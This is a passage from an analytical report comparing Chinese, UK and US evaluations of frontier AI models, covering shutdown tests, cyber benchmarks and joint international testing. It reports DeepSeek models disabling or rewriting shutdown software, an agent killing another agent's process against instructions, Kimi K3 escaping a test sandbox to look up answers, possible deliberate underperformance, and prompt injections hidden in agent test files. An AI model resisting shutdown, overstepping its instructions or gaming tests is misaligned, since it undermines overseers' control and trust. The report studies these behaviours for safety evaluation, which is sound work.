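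The size of that fall suggests that the model usually obeyed a clear instruction about shutdown but often put its task first when it had no such instruction. Companies could reduce the risk with little effort by including one whenever they deploy an agent. This would not protect against users who leave the instruction out, and a failure rate of 2 per cent could still produce many failures in a widely used model. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

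The model did not always follow clear instructions. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told to leave that agent alone. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the model could put finishing the job ahead of caution when its work stalled. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told the Global Times that harm can arise at any point while an agent is working, so companies need to monitor agents in use as well as train them. The memory incident supports his argument because a tester who checked only the finished work could have missed it.

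Fangcun ran its tests through DeepSeek's public interface between 4 and 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release V4.1 Flash-1017 until 17 October. An earlier version of the model helps to explain why testing began before the release. *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek announced a beta test of V4.1 Flash on 8 September. The "1017" in the later model's name appears to refer to the October update.

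Fangcun may have spent the first two weeks testing older DeepSeek models, which it needed for its comparisons. If so, the published figures are for the released model, and Fangcun had at most nine days to test it, which is enough for automated tests. Or Fangcun may have started with an earlier build of V4.1 Flash, in which case some of the figures might be for a slightly different version. Fangcun could settle this by publishing the date and model version for each test.

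### Why the two shutdown rates are not comparable

The rates of 40 and 39 per cent look like a close match, but the two evaluators measured different things:

| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| Behaviour counted | Rewriting a shutdown script | Disabling shutdown software |
| Higher rate | 40% of relevant cases, without guardrails | 39% of tests, after a shutdown warning |
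| Lower rate | 12%, with guardrails | 2%, when told to allow shutdown |

The models differ in size, purpose and release date. The evaluators may also have used different denominators, because Concordia's rate applies only to "relevant cases". For example, if a model has 100 opportunities to resist shutdown, notices the script in 50 of them and rewrites it in 20, the rate is 40 per cent of the cases in which it noticed the script, but 20 per cent of all cases. Concordia may define relevance differently.

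The lower rates are even less comparable, because Concordia added guardrails around the model while Fangcun changed its instructions to the model. A rate of 2 per cent therefore does not show that V4.1 Flash is safer than V4 Pro, or that instructions work better than guardrails. To find out, one team would have to run both models through the same tasks, with and without each protection.

The two studies, by different teams using different tests, agree that a recent DeepSeek model sometimes interfered with its own shutdown and did so much less often under better conditions. Both also found frequent evaluation awareness, so they are better evidence that the behaviour can occur than of how often it would occur in an ordinary office.

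### What is public about Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November 2026. The company restricted the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. According to Sunil and Baptista, Tencent said its internal specialists had found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software or bypass security protections. Tencent also said the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

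Báo Mới reports that Alice, an Israeli-American AI safety start-up, and Fangcun AI reviewed Hy4's risks before Tencent made the model open-weight. Neither appears to have published its findings, so the public evidence on Hy4's safety consists mainly of Tencent's own conclusions. At launch, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days", and it told Reuters that a report on its safety testing would accompany the weights.

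Those conclusions are hard to assess without the details. "No higher risk" could mean no higher than an earlier Tencent model, a rival's model or an internet search. Tencent was much more specific about Hy4's financial skills. Its press release describes a blind test with 213 finance professionals and 579 tasks, and gives scores for three competing models. A system card with that much detail on cyber and biological tests would let outsiders judge whether the safety claims are sound.

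Leaving offensive material out of training is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because an attacker must then teach the model that material as well as remove its refusals. This is harder and more expensive, but still possible, and the ability to find software flaws is useful for attack as well as defence. Tencent had already put *Hy4 Preview* on Hugging Face before outsiders reviewed the final model, so their reviews could not affect the preview.

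In its announcement, Tencent emphasises cyber and biological safety and says less about loss of control. But Hy4 can operate a computer, and Tencent has used it to improve the systems that train smaller models. Fangcun's usual tests of agent behaviour would be especially informative here, so the lack of a published review is more disappointing.

Chinese developers may also have a growing commercial reason to say their models are weak at cyberattacks. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies. The draft covers AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. If the proposal becomes law, a low cyber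 score could help a company sell its model abroad. Outside tests would then be more valuable, and evaluators would have to watch for models that underperform on purpose.

### What testing after release can't show

Concordia and Fangcun both used black-box testing. For an open-weight model, this leaves out the most important attack, in which someone with the weights trains away the model's refusals.

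The DeepSeek assessment did not include the simulated tampering or full access to the weights that Concordia's own open-weight framework recommends. Its finding that adaptive attacks reduced safety by 40 to 65 points is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of how much protection an attacker could remove.

A tester who relies on the developer's interface also has to trust that it provides the same model, with the same settings, that other people use. DeepSeek could in principle have recognised traffic from an evaluator it had hired and treated it differently, though there is no evidence that it did. An evaluator can remove this doubt by running the published weights itself, as the US government institute CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 on cloud-based processors. This takes expensive computing power, which may be why small Chinese evaluators use the interface.

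Concordia published its results about three months after DeepSeek released the August version of V4 Pro, too late to inform the decision to release it. The findings can still help companies choose guardrails and help DeepSeek improve its next model. The Hy4 reviews were better timed because they took place before Tencent planned to publish the weights. Ideally, testers would review models before release, as with Hy4, and be as open about their results as Concordia was.

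### How independent are the evaluators?

DeepSeek chose Concordia and paid for the assessment, so readers have reason to be cautious. The terms address several of the usual problems with paid assessments. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek gave up any right to review or veto the findings, and the fee was agreed in advance, so Concordia could not earn more by reaching a favourable conclusion.

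The published findings also suggest that DeepSeek did not control the outcome, since a company that could edit the report would probably have removed the 40 per cent shutdown figure or the large falls under attack. Concordia could still have softened the evaluation before writing the report, for example by leaving out certain tests, and readers would not be able to see this.

Concordia's business ties are harder to separate from its judgements. It has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to Báo Mới, and it produced the open-weight framework with Z.AI. Its V4 Pro assessment compared the model of one client, DeepSeek, with GLM-5.3, developed by its partner Z.AI. The overall ranking is not favourable to DeepSeek, but a close comparison between partners and other companies would be more convincing if a team without these ties repeated it.

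The terms also can't correct for which models get tested. DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of a version that turned out to be substantially safer than the one before. If developers tend to hire evaluators when they expect a good result, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every evaluator is honest. Developers would remove most of this bias by committing to commission and publish a test of every flagship model.

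Fangcun was more independent of DeepSeek, because it received no money, free computing power or special access from the company. But it develops products as well as doing research, and a widely reported test of a famous model is good publicity for a young company. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Global Times that the aim was to highlight problems common to the whole industry, and that the results did not show safety problems specific to DeepSeek. His point is fair, because other companies' models have behaved in similar ways, but it is also diplomatic, since Fangcun may want developers as customers.

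Its position on Hy4 is less clear, because neither Tencent nor Fangcun appears to have published the terms of the review. Infobae reports that Li also told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness. Tencent used this method for Hy4. Li may well be right, but a reviewer's public support for a developer's method is a reason to publish the review.

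An evaluator can also be independent of developers but not of the state. Z.AI's decision to move its vulnerability findings into official databases suggests that Chinese companies can't always choose what to reveal. An evaluator that discovered a serious weakness in a Chinese model might face similar limits, and outsiders couldn't easily tell what it had left out.

Evaluators are starting to agree on what independence should require. In December 2025 a group that includes METR and the research organisation RAND launched the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency, according to Transformer. In 2026 the European AI Office selected Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The selection criteria included experience of evaluating advanced models, so the invitation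 is a sign of professional recognition but not an accreditation.

Cheng Yuan, who leads Concordia's safety and governance work and co-wrote the V4 Pro report, argues that third-party independence is key to public trust in evaluation results. Having other teams repeat the tests would build even more trust. V4 Pro's weights are public, so a team with enough computing power could rerun the shutdown and jailbreak tests without DeepSeek's permission if Concordia shared its prompts and settings.

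## How does Chinese testing compare with that of the UK and US government institutes?

Chinese researchers now publish cyber tests about as realistic as those of the UK and US government institutes, but the Chinese tests give models less time to finish an attack. The institutes have a bigger lead in early access to models, and UK AISI has done more to compare models with human experts. Cyber testing allows the best comparison between the countries, because UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested Chinese models that evaluators in China have also tested.

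### The UK's 32-step attack

UK AISI's best-known cyber test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from finding out what is on it to taking full control. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

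Recent models usually get ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Attempts by the same model can differ a lot. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, and a tester who ran it only once could easily have concluded that it couldn't complete the attack.

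Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and UK AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised its score. The network is also easier to attack than many real ones because it has no defenders or security software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

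The test is already becoming too easy. A later version of Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", UK AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The institute is building harder tests with active defences.

### Fudan's simulated networks

The closest published Chinese equivalent is Fudan University's *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026), which tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks. In each network, the AI system has to find passwords, gain administrator rights and move from one computer to the next. A separate set of tasks covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including 18 that were not publicly known.

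| | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange networks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 1 | 8 |
| Computers | About 20 | 156 in total, 15 to 23 in each network |
| Length of attack | 32 steps | 3 to 6 computers in each network |
| Limit per attempt | 100 million tokens | 500 actions and two hours |
| Defences | None | Decoys, with antivirus software or a simulated defender in some networks |
| Available to other testers | No | Yes |

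The 32 steps and the 500 actions are different units. Each step in the UK test is a stage of the attack, which may take a model many actions to complete.

Fudan's networks have more realistic defences. In some of them, an AI agent plays a defender who watches for signs such as repeated failed logins. Some computers restart during the attack, so the model has to keep its access. Few testers have gone this far because tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and their value depends on the defenders' skill, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Using an AI agent as the defender is probably much cheaper than hiring people, but a weak agent would make the attackers look better than they are.

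Testing against these defences produced findings that The Last Ones can't provide. When antivirus software removed a model's malicious code, the model could often rewrite it and get back in. But models repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs, so a competent security team might have caught them.

The UK test better measures whether a model can sustain a long attack. Fudan's two-hour limit probably cut many attempts short, since GLM-5.1 used 111 minutes on average and Kimi K2.6 used 104. A model on a slow server could therefore score badly even if it had the skill to continue. No published Chinese test combines an attack as long as the UK's 32 steps with a comparable budget. The chained tasks in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's PACEbench are much shorter.

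Fudan has published its networks and testing software, so other teams can repeat the experiment, which they can't easily do with The Last Ones. But future models may train on the published material or look it up during a test. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Kimi K3 looked up the answers on GitHub during a test that the security firm Frontier Security ran using UK AISI's software.

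### How CAISI estimates China's lag

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US commerce department. In autumn 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also cites concerns about censorship and the rapid spread of Chinese models. The evaluation was therefore partly about commercial and political competition, which is relevant when interpreting CAISI's rankings.

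The finding on cost had changed by May 2026, when CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, based on tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The chance that a model solves a task is

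1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. CAISI then put the models on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

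DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI, rather than DeepSeek, chose the benchmarks, and did so before seeing the results. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek's model is unlikely to have been trained on their questions. The estimate is less informative about cyberattacks, which were only one of the five subjects. CAISI used a single cyber benchmark and estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

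The same method could help Concordia AI compare its monitoring results from before and after a change of tests, because the method can put all the models on one scale once a few of them have been run on both the old and new tests.

### How hard each side pushes the models

CyBench scores suggest that CAISI elicits more ability from models than Chinese evaluators did in 2025. The best model in CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking and other models solved 73.5 per cent of the tasks. The best score in Concordia's report on the third quarter of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's best in July 2025 was 25 per cent. Newer models probably don't explain the whole difference, because CAISI and Concordia both tested GPT-5. Better tools and more generous limits are a likely explanation, since the Shanghai laboratory allowed only 30 messages per task.

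Fudan's 2026 work shows that Chinese teams have improved. The researchers ran most models with the agent software their developers recommend, gave them standard hacking tools and allowed three attempts at each task. They also repeated the tests with hints to find out where the models were getting stuck. GPT-5.5's success rate on the network tasks rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent when the hints described the network's layout and weaknesses. The remaining failures must therefore have other causes, such as trouble exploiting a known flaw or connecting the stages of an attack.

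The institutes have not drawn out as much capability from Chinese open-weight models as a determined attacker could. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that the institute did no special elicitation and probably underestimated the models slightly. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, the testers only retried it a few times. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends. These are reasonable ways to compare models, but they do not show what someone could achieve by training a model further for hacking.

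### The same models in different tests

Evaluators in all three countries have tested DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models on cyber tasks. These results come from the Fudan study, CAISI's May report, UK AISI's July report on open-weight models, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Model | Tester | Test | Result | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
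| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Capture-the-flag tasks | 32% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Liu and colleagues | Fudan networks | 12.2% | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.1 | Liu and colleagues | Fudan networks | 11.4% | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Step 11 of 32 | Step 28.5 (average) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Liu and colleagues | Fudan networks | 5.7% | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 (average) |
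| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Browser flaws (ExploitBench) | Full exploit in 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 (average) |

All the testers found that the best American models were well ahead. Fudan's agreement is especially useful because a Chinese university has no obvious reason to exaggerate an American lead. The size of the lead is much less certain, because a score of 12 per cent on Fudan's networks can't be compared directly with 11 steps out of 32 on the UK's, and the versions of GLM and Kimi tested also differed.

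The UK and US government institutes give different figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short cyber tasks, UK AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 Pro and was not among the best cyber models of its time. CAISI's figure of eight months also covers mathematics and science, so it doesn't contradict either result. The UK results suggest that V4 Pro has good individual skills but struggles to sustain a long attack.

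The ranking of the Chinese models also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 got further than V4 Pro on the UK network, while GLM-5.1 and V4 Pro were almost level at Fudan. GLM-5.2 is a newer version than GLM-5.1, which may fully explain the different results. Fudan's percentages appear to come from only 41 targets, so the difference between GLM-5.1 and V4 Pro is less than one target per attempt.

Some of GPT-5.5's lead in the Fudan results could also come from a better match with its agent software. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models. DeepSeek and GLM had no agent software of their own, so the researchers ran them in Anthropic's Claude Code. Running every model in one neutral program as well would show how much of the lead came from this match.

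The testers also handled safeguards differently. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Fudan tested the public version of Claude Opus 4.7, which refused to continue in 12 trials, and excluded those trials from the model's score. Opus 4.7 scored 15 per cent on the networks and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 13 per cent, but this small gap is weak evidence that the two models have similar abilities.

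Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro could not complete an attack on a live target by itself, which is consistent with the earlier UK and Fudan results, although Concordia tested a newer version. This conclusion does not extend to all Chinese open-weight models, because Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Its other nine attempts must have ended at about step 15 on average. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

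*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security evaluator Irregular, presents the same model as more capable. Irregular ran its own copy and found Kimi K3 particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack. This fits the result on The Last Ones, where the model starts with access to the network. In ExploitBench, the model has the harder task of turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into full control of the program. Kimi K3 never managed this, so it may be more dangerous to a poorly maintained company network than to well-defended software.

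### Comparisons with people

UK AISI sorts its short cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Of the 70 tasks in its study of open-weight models, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. The results therefore show roughly which kind of professional a model resembles, though the top level has too few tasks for a precise result.

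The human comparisons in Chinese cyber tests mostly come from training platforms and past competitions, so they don't show how a typical professional would do under the same conditions as the model. The UK's 20-hour estimate has a similar weakness because it relies on an expert's guess about the time needed rather than on observing people attempt the whole attack.

The UK's lead is larger in biology and chemistry, where the institute has its own expert baseline, while the Shanghai laboratory took its expert scores from existing benchmarks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models first matched the experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60 per cent. Open-ended questions are harder to answer by guessing than the multiple-choice questions that Chinese evaluators have often used.

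The Shanghai laboratory's persuasion study showed that recruiting participants is not the obstacle for Chinese researchers. UK AISI has also run large-scale persuasion experiments, which were peer-reviewed and published in *Science*.

No published Chinese trial has tested whether a model helps people carry out hazardous biological or chemical work. This is a serious gap because Chinese evaluators have only knowledge tests and computer predictions for some of the worst risks. The gap could reflect a lack of skill, or just a lack of secure laboratories and official approval.

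### Access, money and skill

The UK institute works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before people use a model widely, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This access is an advantage that affects results even when Chinese testers are equally skilled. For example, Fudan could not ask Anthropic to turn off the safeguards that stopped 12 of its trials.

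The institutes lose much of this advantage when they test Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public. The outside reviews of Tencent's Hy4 suggest that Chinese evaluators may be better placed to see domestic models early.

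Tse and colleagues count a wider pool of evaluators among the main benefits of open weights, and point out that testers can use the same tools as attackers. So in any country, lack of access is a poor excuse for shallow testing of open-weight models.

These tests can be inexpensive to run. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts with V4 Pro would therefore cost about $12. Fudan could probably raise its two-hour limit for the cheaper models without much extra funding.

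Building the tests and running very large models cost far more. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build Fudan's benchmark. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running a private copy requires many specialised processors. This hardware requirement is a bigger obstacle for small evaluators such as Fangcun AI.

In cyber testing, the remaining difference in skill looks small. Fudan's researchers built realistic networks, wrote software that checks automatically whether an attack succeeded, and studied why the models failed. During the tests, the models found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. Recognising and confirming such a flaw takes practical security expertise.

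### What secret testing could change

The UK and US institutes know more than they publish, because some government testing stays private for months or permanently. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025 but did not publish an analysis until July 2026. CAISI keeps some of its test questions secret, and the new US process for evaluating cyber risks is classified.

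The same is probably true of China. The state's computer security bodies could have built tests as demanding as the UK's without announcing them, though there is no public evidence that they have. If they have, their results might never reach the researchers in Shanghai and Beijing who publish evaluations and meet foreign experts.

The comparison is least reliable for biological and chemical weapons, because every government has good reason to keep its methods and findings secret. China appears to lag in trials with human participants, but this may be partly because it publishes fewer of them. In cyber, Fudan's published work already shows a fairly high level of skill, so secret Chinese tests would change the comparison less.

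## Would Chinese evaluators bring expertise to joint testing or mainly receive it?

Chinese evaluators would probably both contribute expertise and receive it. They could contribute most by designing cyber and agent tests, testing in Chinese and explaining how Chinese open-weight models behave. They would learn most about running trials with human participants and getting comparable results from teams in several countries. None of the three joint exercises run by the network of national institutes lists a Chinese institution as a participant, so this is a judgement based on what those exercises required and what Chinese groups have published.

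### What past joint exercises required

In autumn 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to find out whether separate teams would get the same results. They tested it on school mathematics and reading comprehension, and the US institute also tested it in 14 languages. The tests were too easy to reveal much about the model.

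The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams' mathematics scores at first differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

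The gap in reading comprehension scores arose because the US team put more work into its prompts. It gave the model detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The same model scored 73.3 with the UK team's basic instructions.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

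The same nine participants then tested agents in the network's largest exercise so far. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used English and eight other languages, including Mandarin. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, such as a fake email program. Participants translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Two unnamed models acted as agents, two others marked their work, and then people did too.

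The agents behaved acceptably in 46 and 23 per cent of cases on average, but a single pass rate was hard to interpret because some tasks required the agent to refuse, while others required it to do harmless work and ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. Agents often resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi, not more cautious, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

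In the cyber strand, UK AISI, the European AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on CyBench and on InterCode, a set of 79 simpler tasks. Each model had ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could still hold back a stronger model. One model did worse when its output was made more random, but the analysis and the summary name different models. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Evaluators who had not read the transcripts could have mistaken some of these faults for a lack of ability.

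### The jobs in a joint exercise

A joint exercise on catastrophic risks would need the same kinds of work, plus specialists in the risk itself. Chinese groups are much stronger in some of these jobs than in others:

| Job | Likely role of Chinese groups | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Describing threats | Match in cyber, learn in biology | The Shanghai AI Laboratory has detailed cyber scenarios but said its biology findings needed more threat modelling |
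| Designing tasks | Add | Fudan built networks with decoys and simulated defenders |
| Testing in Chinese | Add | Companies have had to assess public chatbots in China since 2023 |
| Elicitation of Chinese open-weight models | Could add, but unproven | Evaluators have ties to developers, but Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only through its interface |
| Running agents | Match | Fudan and the Shanghai laboratory have run agents that attack networks and copy themselves |
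| Biological and chemical expertise | Mostly learn | Peking University screens toxin designs by computer, but no published Chinese trial tests hazardous laboratory work |
| Scoring | Match on automatic checks, learn on human marking | Fudan checks whether an attack worked, but ForesightSafety Bench relies mostly on one AI judge |
| Replication | Learn at first | Fudan publishes its test software, but independent repeats of Chinese tests are rare |

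The network already has fluency in Chinese, and Australia handled the Mandarin part of the agent exercise. Testing in Chinese also requires close knowledge of local software, payment systems and common scams, which evaluators in China could add. The Singapore team made a similar local adaptation for Hindi when it replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one. In one Mandarin task that required Chinese names, the agents planned and replied in Chinese but passed English values to their tools, so they only partly completed it.

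The Mandarin results also suggest that such help would be useful. The larger agent acted safely on 56 per cent of malicious fraud requests in English but 38 per cent in Mandarin. The AI judges were also less reliable in Mandarin. On leaks of sensitive information, the better judge disagreed with human markers in 52 per cent of Mandarin cases, compared with 20 per cent of English ones. The Mandarin figures are higher than the overall range that Seah and colleagues give for any language, perhaps because the two calculations treat unclear cases differently. A team in China could mark the same transcripts independently to help separate the models' mistakes from problems with translation or marking.

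Evaluators would agree more easily on fraud than on political content. Chinese rules treat some political speech as unsafe, so a Chinese and a British evaluator could both understand an answer correctly and still give it opposite marks.

For elicitation, the most useful thing Chinese evaluators could bring may be code and advice for interpreting models' requests to use tools. The format of these requests differs between models, and test software that misreads it makes a capable model look incapable. In the cyber strand, UK AISI suggested using model providers' code to convert the models' output into the format its Inspect software expects. Chinese evaluators could get such code and advice from developers they already work with. The Shanghai laboratory has also run CyBench on Inspect, so a joint cyber test could start with software that both sides know.

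Chinese groups have the most to gain from the network's habits in replication. The Shanghai laboratory's text and table are inconsistent on whether any model got past a firewall, and Fudan's second replication study was a repeat by the same team. Another institute could probably settle the firewall question in a few days by reading the logs. Network members have made similar mistakes, so they differ from the Chinese groups less in individual skill than in having partners who check their work.

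### The case that they would contribute

Chinese researchers can supply tests that the network needs. Seah and colleagues found few suitable public tests for agents, had to adapt some tasks written for chatbots, and suggested that future exercises might use purpose-built tests. Fudan's simulated networks and Peking University's toxin benchmark show that Chinese groups can build difficult tests from scratch.

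The network has already used Chinese work. Thirty-one of the tasks in each language, about a fifth of the total, came from Agent-SafetyBench, which Tsinghua researchers developed. The exercise was about methods, so no institute relied on those tasks to decide whether a model was dangerous, but government evaluators in nine jurisdictions thought them good enough to translate and run.

China also has enough capable groups to divide the work and do several jobs at once. Fudan could build cyber tasks, the Shanghai laboratory could run large models, Peking University could advise on protein design, and Concordia AI could coordinate with partners abroad.

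Chinese evaluators' knowledge of Chinese models would be valuable outside China, because people around the world download these models. Xiaomi, Z.AI and DeepSeek have described how their agents searched for answers outside the test environment. Evaluators who knew about this behavior could design a sandbox that prevented it, so foreign testers would not waste runs on a model that had looked up the solution.

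Chinese evaluators could bring knowledge of how their tests work in practice, which foreign institutes can't get by downloading the published tasks. Participants rewrote some borrowed tools by hand, and several simulated tools still behaved unlike the real software. People who had built the tests could have explained which parts were fragile and which answers were ambiguous.

### The case that they would mainly receive

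Some of the most valuable knowledge in this field comes from work that Chinese evaluators have rarely done in public. They have seldom tested a model before release and have published no uplift trial involving hazardous laboratory work. Reading a paper about such a trial may not teach a scientist how to recruit suitable volunteers, keep the materials harmless or decide when to stop. Members of the network could teach these skills, and Chinese groups could offer less in return.

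Chinese groups also depend heavily on foreign tests. The Shanghai laboratory borrowed all its biology and chemistry tests, and most of the named tests in Concordia's monitor came from abroad. On this view, Chinese evaluators would enter joint testing with local copies of methods their partners had invented.

Borrowing tests is weak evidence of a lack of skill, however, because the network borrows them too. Nearly all the tasks in its agent exercise came from existing benchmarks, and the cyber strand used CAISI's version of a test whose development Stanford researchers had led. Early access to models is also a poor measure of skill. The network's first exercise used a model that anyone could download, and a joint test could likewise use a Chinese open-weight model.

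Limited disclosure is a more serious problem. Chinese developers publish few safety results, and evaluators may not be free to report every weakness they find in a domestic model. If foreign institutes shared their logs and Chinese participants could share only final scores, most of the practical knowledge would flow to China. Participants could deal with this by agreeing in advance to share the same kinds of records.

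### Why a participant can do both

Participants in the network's exercises can both contribute expertise and receive it, because the exercises give them different jobs. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and also joined the analysis of cyber tests that others had run. Singapore helped lead the first exercise and still found an error of more than 6 points in its own mathematics score.

Each side can also learn from the other in the same piece of work. If a Chinese engineer helped UK AISI get GLM working properly, the British team would learn how to run the model, and the engineer would see how the team builds its agent software and decides when a model has had enough attempts.

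Whether Chinese evaluators would mainly contribute or receive expertise would depend mostly on the subject of the test. They would probably contribute more than they received in a cyber test of Chinese open-weight models, especially if it included Chinese-language targets. In a biological uplift trial, they would mostly learn from their partners, at least at first. In an exercise on agents that resist shutdown, the exchange would be more even, because evaluators everywhere are struggling with models that recognise when they are being tested.

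The order of the exercises therefore matters. If the first one covered biology, the subject on which Chinese evaluators have published least, participants could conclude that China had little to offer overall.

### Could shared methods leak dangerous knowledge?

According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), cooperation on safety could backfire by improving dangerous capabilities in general, helping a rival catch up, exposing national secrets or giving someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper singles out evaluations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as work that involves sensitive information.

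A good biology test concentrates on the steps that specialists think are hardest, so a person who reads all the tasks learns where a weapons programme is likely to get stuck and perhaps how to solve the problem. The answer key is even more sensitive. A government would have good reason to refuse to share either with a rival's evaluators, however skilled or well-meaning.

Institutes can avoid much of this danger by choosing harmless tasks. The 2024 exercise used school mathematics and still revealed two faults that could have spoiled a test of weapons knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues find that shared protocols and ways of verifying facts about AI systems may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices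 were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information.

Where a test does involve hazardous material, institutes could withhold that part, which Canada's institute calls "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI.

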